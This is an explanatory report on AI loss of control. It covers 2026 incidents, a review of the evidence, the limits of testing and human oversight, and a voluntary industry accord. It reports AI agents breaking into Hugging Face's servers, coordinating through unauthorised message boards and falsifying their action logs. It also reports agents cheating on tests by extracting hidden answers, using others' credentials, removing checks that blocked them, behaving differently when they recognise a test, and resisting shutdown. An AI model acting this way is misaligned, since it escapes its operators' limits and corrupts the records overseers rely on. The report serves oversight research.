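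This experiment did not repeat Palisade's, so Grok 4.6's low rate doesn't show that xAI has fixed what was wrong with Grok 4. The benchmark tests also replayed recorded histories without executing commands, so the models had no way to prevent a real shutdown. *The Law of Stop* points out that output resisting shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. An operator who controls that program can stop the model whatever it writes. The incidents of 2026 are more worrying because agents gained access to systems that their operators had meant to keep from them.

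### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the best source on what the agents did and why.

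In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which made some tasks unintentionally impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another.

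OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, of which about 1,200 (no more than 6%) eventually used the main message board. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. These agents were not a random sample, because most had already started to cheat before they found the others.

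About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release and describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that detect dangerous hacking activity.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

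The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the information to help the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather it. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. This tendency could have contributed at Hugging Face. Training may also be a simpler explanation. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's terms did not allow it to investigate this claim.

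At least a fifth of the agents METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in 96 of about 1,300 records. The trials were all small, and when agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The falsified entries could still mislead an investigator who has to rely on the same records.

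OpenAI had some warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, investigated, replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July and let experiments restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents were using the new copy to exchange messages. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

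The records were too long for three people to read, so METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. The main counts are fairly reliable, because METR traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. METR's account of the agents' motives depends more on which passages the model selected.

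### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These breaches are harder to interpret than the one at Hugging Face because, in a misconfigured evaluation, a model can mistake a real system for a practice target and damage it while following its instructions as it interprets them.

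The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published figures that include runs without incident. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent and typical, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 14%. Like the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, these actions occurred in tests of hacking skill, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this while booking flights or tidying a spreadsheet.

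The Decoder reports that METR has a list of 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The problem extends beyond one company or one week. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents were running, and a longer list next year could just reflect better reporting.

Small rates still matter when developers run so many agents. If 8% of 20,000 agents took an unsanctioned action online, that would be 1,600 agents, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean two. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape from test environments, and reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent it. No developer could guarantee a rate of zero, but one that runs tens of thousands of agents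 needs a rate far below any yet measured in these tests.

### A rehearsal for takeover or a badly bounded test

Christiano, who considers the risk of an AI takeover exceptionally high, thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, the attack lacked two main escalations: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim to take over completely.

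METR's findings lend some support to this comparison. The agents pooled what they knew, divided the work, acquired credentials and computing power that nobody had meant them to have, and looked for ways to falsify their records. They did this to pass a test, as instrumental convergence would predict, since more access helps with trivial goals as well as grand ones. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

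Sceptics see a badly bounded test, and the same report also supports their view. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and, in some cases, enough budget to run for days. It connected them to a shared repository that had already failed once. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that known controls would have prevented the attack. This is plausible, because the agents organised it mainly through that repository, and giving each agent its own copy would have closed the channel.

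Archer and Suhendra hold that language models only continue a story. That fits how quickly newcomers to the message board adopted its plans. It fits less well with agents that wrote down why the attack was wrong and then joined it, though Archer and Suhendra could answer that stating an objection is different from taking responsibility for a plan.

The two readings differ most over what the agents would have done if the barriers had been better or the stakes higher. Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between them.

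A first check would be to run the same model only on tasks that have solutions. If cheating nearly disappeared, the sceptics would be right to blame the test. If many agents still cheated when an honest solution was available, the cause would lie in the model's training.

Researchers could also simulate people resisting the agents. When Hugging Face cut off the last agents, several waited, which is evidence against the idea that they saw people as obstacles. But they may not have known that people had intervened, since one attributed the errors to an overloaded service. In a simulation, researchers could tell agents explicitly that a person had revoked their access, then count how many tried to get it back.

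The third kind of evidence is in the training history. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that used them earned higher scores, training would have reinforced the habit, and later models could acquire it too. If the boards made no difference to scores, the July attack would look more like the result of one unlucky set-up.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse under other conditions. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, The Decoder reports. METR could not do so here because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, a sensible precaution with a dangerous model but one that also prevents the most informative experiments.

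The present evidence favours the sceptics' explanation of how the attack became possible, but they explain less well why over 90% of the established agents on the board joined an attack that they had called unethical in their own reasoning. Stopping the agents from communicating through the shared repository would have made it harder for them to act together, but would not have changed how they responded to an opportunity.

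### What "weakly plausible" means

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed how well published studies measure what they claim to measure. They identified eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, selected 19 empirical studies that tested for them, and scored each study separately for every property it covered.

Three of the authors independently judged each study on three points:

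- Construct validity: does the test measure the property itself? A model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it and know nothing about its own situation.
- Content validity: does the test cover the whole property? A study of sudden threats of shutdown misses a model that slowly gathers resources.
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

A study could score "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each point, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" scores made the evidence strong, and Uuk and colleagues label the property "highly plausible" if the study found it and "highly implausible" if it did not. With fewer than two, they label it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The blackmail experiment scored "proceed with caution"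 on all three points as evidence of self-preservation, so they label that property "weakly plausible".

To see how much depended on their own judgement, Uuk and colleagues also estimated what stricter and more generous raters would have concluded.

| Property | Scored studies | Strict raters | Verdict | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
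| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
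| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work well in training. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Situational awareness is the only property on which different raters could reach opposite verdicts. Strategic deception has the broadest support, and even strict raters would rate it "weakly plausible". None of the studies scored "reasonable" for external validity.

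Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", and Uuk and colleagues use the same phrase for the evidence on loss of control as a whole. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of an outcome. If loss of control were nearly certain but every study of it used a toy scenario, the verdict would still be "weakly plausible". The verdicts also can't be multiplied to get a probability, because nobody knows how the eight properties combine or whether together they would be enough for loss of control.

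The scoring rules also prevent weak evidence from adding up. Ten more studies as weak as the existing ones could all find strategic deception without changing the verdict on it. This is reasonable if the studies share a flaw, such as telling the model to pursue a goal at any cost, but too strict if their flaws differ, because independent studies with different weaknesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. However, Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured those with dramatic results.

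The review's main limitation is its age. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it covers systems only up to the middle of that year. Its verdict on situational awareness now looks out of date, since GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time when outside testers examined it. The review also predates the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence than the older experiments where they are weakest, because nobody designed the situation to provoke an attack and the victim was real. It is weaker evidence in other ways, since there was no comparison group and almost all the attackers ran on one model.

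Uuk and colleagues doubt that experiments can close this gap for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a system can copy itself across the internet would require letting it try. Researchers who refuse to do that will have to learn some of what they want to know from accidents, which makes access to the records and models involved more important.

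## Can people test and supervise a system that keeps learning?

Developers and regulators want to find problems before they cause accidents, so they test models before release and assign people to supervise them in use. Both methods work best on products that change little after release. A system that keeps learning general skills can gain a skill that nobody tested for, and it can work faster than people can check.

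### What a test before release can establish

A program that reads handwritten postcodes has a single, fixed task. If testers draw 300 envelopes at random from the post and the program reads every one correctly, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. A program that misread 1% of envelopes would read 300 in a row correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The calculation holds as long as future envelopes resemble the ones in the test.

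Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask a general learner to do, so testers choose tasks they think are important, such as breaking into a server or planning an experiment. A model that succeeds at a task has the skill, but one that fails may have it too, because it might succeed with a better prompt, more time or different tools. Tests therefore put a lower limit on what a general model can do, but the decision to release it depends on an upper limit.

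### Running out of hard tasks

METR tries to estimate the limit by measuring how long a task a model can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. METR runs the model on many tasks, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

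This works only with enough tasks near the crossing point. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Long tasks are expensive to add because METR usually pays professionals to do them for comparison. If it added 20 tasks that each take four working weeks, and three people attempted each one, the work would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years for one person. A large team could finish in a couple of months, but by then developers might have released models that needed even longer tasks to test them.

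In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. One remedy would be to have AI systems write the tests. METR tried this as one of its new tasks, but its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

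Scores also depend on how testers treat cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and above 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

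METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on METR's judgement, since the test produced no usable result. How to count stolen answers also depends partly on what the test is for, because stealing an answer demonstrates a skill that matters for control, even though it does not show that the model can do the task.

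Tests can also make models look more capable than they are in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messier. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than METR's trend suggests. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of rapid automation, but it is less reassuring about safety. Breaking into a computer is a clear-cut task, since the attacker can tell at once whether it worked.

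### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Researchers suspect that GPT-6 Astra may do this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

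Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In November, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The line identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it.

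The author calls this result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. But it shows how a developer could be misled. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the traps in the same researcher's wider benchmark, which suggested that Anthropic had largely solved the problem, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have a loophole.

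Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, although people usually worry about the reverse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, also cited by OpenAI, that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

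The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use. Their behavior depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack.

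Six models are a small sample, and Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match test cases to real ones. If the pattern is general, however, developers can't correct a model's safety score for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because they would have to know what the model thought the test was for.

More realistic tests help, but they go out of date. OpenAI says a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Even when a test replays a real conversation, the model can tell it is being tested if its tools' simulated answers are inconsistent.

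A good result may also be harder to interpret than a bad one. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, it would be unclear whether the model was honest or just evading the monitors, as it is when developers have penalised a model for cheating. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

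### Skills that arrive after the test

Even a perfect test measures only the combination of model and software that was tested. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness (the software that runs the model), and adjusts the harness if it causes failures unrelated to the model's ability. A customer may still run the same model with a better harness. As the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra showed, changing the harness can make a large difference without any new training.

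Nobody can test every combination of tools in advance. If customers can switch 20 tools on or off independently, there are more than a million (2^20) possible set-ups. Most will be no more dangerous than the standard one, but a few may let the model do something that no single tool allows. For example, a model that can only read a company's email, or only send payments, is easier to test than one that can do both.

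An agent's stored notes also change how it behaves. After a month in an office, it may have hundreds of pages of instructions to itself, with shortcuts that worked and passwords people gave it. Two copies of the same model in different offices could therefore behave quite differently.

A model can also improve after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues note that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply at that stage, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A customer who pays for more computation may therefore get a more capable system than the one described in the safety report. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and the original developer may never find out.

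Repeating the test after every change works well when updates are occasional. But a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so if an agent's notes or weights changed every day, the results would describe a version that was already a week or two old.

Developers can also test a model with better tools than they plan to offer, and leave a safety margin by treating a model that comes close to a dangerous skill as if it had that skill. This covers the kinds of improvement they expect, such as better search or longer memory, but not skills nobody thought to test, so someone still has to watch what the system does.

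### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes this supervision a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess who can get a loan. Once the rules for such systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

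- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The organisation using a high-risk system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

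This is a sensible description of good supervision, and it fits a narrow system fairly well. A loan officer can learn that a credit model is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and check those cases more carefully. The law assumes that the system's limits are known and stay the same long enough for someone to learn them. With a general learner, even the provider may not know its limits.

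Article 14 also relies on overseers having the ability and time to tell good output from bad. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could give a well-trained employee a clear display and a working stop button, and the employee could still approve nearly everything.

### How well people supervise machines

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students who relied on it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When the computer recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

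Experts are less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions from an AI system, but they still often are. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists were judging a kind of image they see every working day, whereas someone supervising a system that learns general skills may have to judge work in many fields.

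Article 14 is meant to reduce automation bias by keeping overseers aware of it. That may help a little, but in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Its effect on teams is a reason for caution about the two-person rule, since both people may defer to the same machine.

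Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws that require human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. It also shifts blame from the agency that bought the algorithm to the employee who failed to overrule it.

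Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on a person to correct it. They would have to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. This is a better test than asking whether a human is present. It is also harder to meet for a system that learns general skills, because a study showing that people can correct it in one job is little evidence that they can correct it in the next.

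Human oversight can still be useful even if his argument is right. The radiologists overruled some bad suggestions, and an overseer who catches a fifth of the errors still prevents some harm. The danger is that a company or agency takes greater risks because it believes the overseer will catch nearly all the errors.

### When output doubles

The best recent evidence on how supervision changes when AI increases the amount of work comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. The study had records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering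 January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated AI reviewer checked | About 19% | About 84% |
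| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

These percentages understate the change because the total was also growing. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 11 had no human review. Later there were roughly 310, and about 99 had none, nine times as many. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have divided a fixed amount of attention among more pull requests.

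Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This supports the view that much human review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers made up for the reduction in it. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The measures would also miss a security hole that nobody has exploited yet.

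The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the study can't show exactly how much of the increase AI caused. The growth in the review load is much more certain because it is a simple count.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a November study of how developers are adapting, also reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It describes one company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. According to research reviewed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), when people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. Steering can improve the result, but a person who has helped shape a change can no longer check it independently.

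### What a small sample misses

If people can't review everything, they can review a random sample. The following example is an illustration and does not come from a study. An agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful, and a reviewer checks 2% of them at random. Each harmful action has a 98% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all ten escape is:

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

If a system takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, a reviewer who checks a random 200 will probably report that they were all fine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action, the reviewer would have to check about 2,600 actions, or 26% of the total. This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only half, the chance that a review of 200 actions misses all ten harmful ones rises from about 82% to about 90%.

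Random sampling is still useful for estimating how often common mistakes happen. If 10% of an agent's actions were faulty, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 faulty ones. But sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and a single rare event may do serious damage if the agent can delete a database or send money abroad.

### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Sampling can't help if the overseer doesn't recognise bad work. To study how far a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated both sides with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is:

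p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating at the game, and E_H is its opponent's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A gap of 400 points in Arena scores means voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of 11. The table gives the estimated success of oversight at that gap.

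| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but that is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates also assume the best number of steps in what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to work, so a chain of five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

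More encouragingly, greater general ability helped overseers more than their opponents in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponents more, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. Designers could therefore look for forms of supervision in which the overseer has a natural advantage.

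These were simple games, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. An overseer's 10% success rate in one game also doesn't mean that a system would escape supervision 90% of the time over a whole project. An overseer with a 10% chance of catching each of ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of catching at least one. That helps little if the system's first success is irreversible, or if the system waits for a good opportunity and tries only once.

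Overseers can often read a model's reasoning before it acts, an advantage that these games mostly leave out. But OpenAI has found that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

### Making limited attention go further

Defenders of human oversight reply that AI can do most of the reading, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, while people concentrate on what it finds. This can catch bugs that engineers miss, as Anthropic found with its automated reviewer.

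But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The most overloaded teams may have adopted it first, so the survey does not show that AI review fails to help. The developers who used it also worried about relying on it too much. A person who checks only what an AI reviewer flags can fall into automation bias towards the reviewer as well.

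A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will both miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 30% if they miss the same faults. A company that uses copies of the same model to write and check its code is closer to the second case, so it would be wise to use a different model or a conventional testing program for at least part of the checking.

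People can also check risky actions more often than harmless ones. In the earlier illustration, suppose a screening program picks out 200 of the agent's 10,000 actions because they involve money, passwords or deletion, and these include eight of the ten harmful ones. A reviewer who checks these 200 does no more work than before but sees eight harmful actions instead of probably none. *The Oversight Game* (2025) supports the general idea with a proof that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety if the interaction between the person and the agent meets certain conditions.

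The screening program has to recognize risky actions, which is difficult when a system keeps acquiring new skills. It will miss a harmful action that resembles routine work, and an agent that learned which actions get reviewed might choose others. Reviewers can guard against this by spending part of their time on a random sample. If they checked 150 actions flagged as risky and 50 chosen at random, they would lose some of their chance of finding familiar problems but gain a small chance of finding new ones.

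Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a stronger reply, which is to limit what the system has permission to do. If an agent can propose payments but not send them, a reviewer only has to check the proposed payments and can ignore thousands of other steps. Such limits work even when a test has missed a skill, because a model that turns out to be good at moving money still can't send a payment itself.

Software that the agent cannot change has to enforce the limits. Infobae reports that OpenAI now gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures, and that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and removing checks that blocked them. An instruction to stay within certain permissions would not have stopped these models, but a payment system that requires a second person's physical key might have.

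Strict permissions also make an agent less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them after a few months without trouble. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much human review they do and how thorough it is, decide in advance which changes can skip it, and keep track of the code that people no longer review. Companies could treat permissions similarly, by requiring a new evaluation before an agent gets access to another system and withdrawing access it has stopped using. This would limit how many new skills could do damage before anyone noticed, though it would not reveal all of them.

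## Voluntary governance and who can stop a system under it

Restricting an agent's permissions works only while somebody keeps the restrictions in place. A company that requires a second key for every payment can drop the requirement next quarter if it slows the business down. Human control of AI therefore depends partly on who has authority over the companies that build and run it. Governance is weak when it names human control as a goal but gives nobody the power to enforce it. Six questions help to tell weak governance from strong:

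- Who sets the limit, and who can loosen it?
- Who sees the evidence?
- Does the check come before the act?
- Who can order a stop?
- What follows a breach?
- Who is left out?

A typical restaurant hygiene law does well on most of these. Lawmakers set the rules, and the owner can't change them. The inspector sees the kitchen rather than relying on the owner's description. If she finds rats, she can close the restaurant that day, and an owner who reopens without permission faces a fine. But in many places a restaurant can open before anyone inspects it, and people who sell food from home may escape inspection. Governance can have gaps like these and still be useful. A missing power to order a stop is more serious, because even with clear limits and good evidence, people can see things going wrong but can't stop them.

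### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement about controlling the most capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Meta had by then joined Anthropic and OpenAI in disclosing that models had reached beyond their test environments.

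The signatories committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which comes to this:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
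2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company has a monitor that should alert staff whenever an agent leaves its sandbox. The internal team stages 100 escapes and finds that the monitor misses 30, so engineers improve it. The external auditor then stages another 100, using methods the company hasn't seen, and the monitor misses 15. The committee receives that number and asks the chief executive what he plans to do about it. Each layer can catch what the people before it overlooked or chose not to report. Mondaq's legal commentary on the accord notes that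 banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use this arrangement so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls.

The accord does not require the company to stop using the model while its monitor misses 15 escapes in 100, to fix the monitor by a deadline, or to tell anyone outside the company. The committee could urge the full board to replace the chief executive, but directors already had that power before the accord. That power is also weaker at some companies than at others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

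The words "as intended" also let a company choose how well its monitor has to work. If the company designed its monitor to catch 70 escapes in 100, the auditor could truthfully report that it was doing better than intended. Such an audit establishes whether a company does what it set out to do, but not whether that is enough. The accord has no standard for what is enough, so each company in effect sets its own limit and can loosen it.

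The accord also contains no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Mondaq adds that it has no rules on who may audit, how they should test or whether anyone must publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might still be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but a company that admitted it had skipped the audit would not have deceived anyone.

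Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord's main flaw is its lack of rules for auditors. She warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One might hire the firm that helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from rules that required accredited auditors, but her description of the gap is accurate, and Mondaq's commentary reaches the same conclusion. Her remedy of accreditation deserves more caution, because accreditation shows that an auditor follows recognised procedures, and nobody yet has a procedure that reliably shows what a general learner can do.

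On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which The Standard published in a Reuters report:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
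| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

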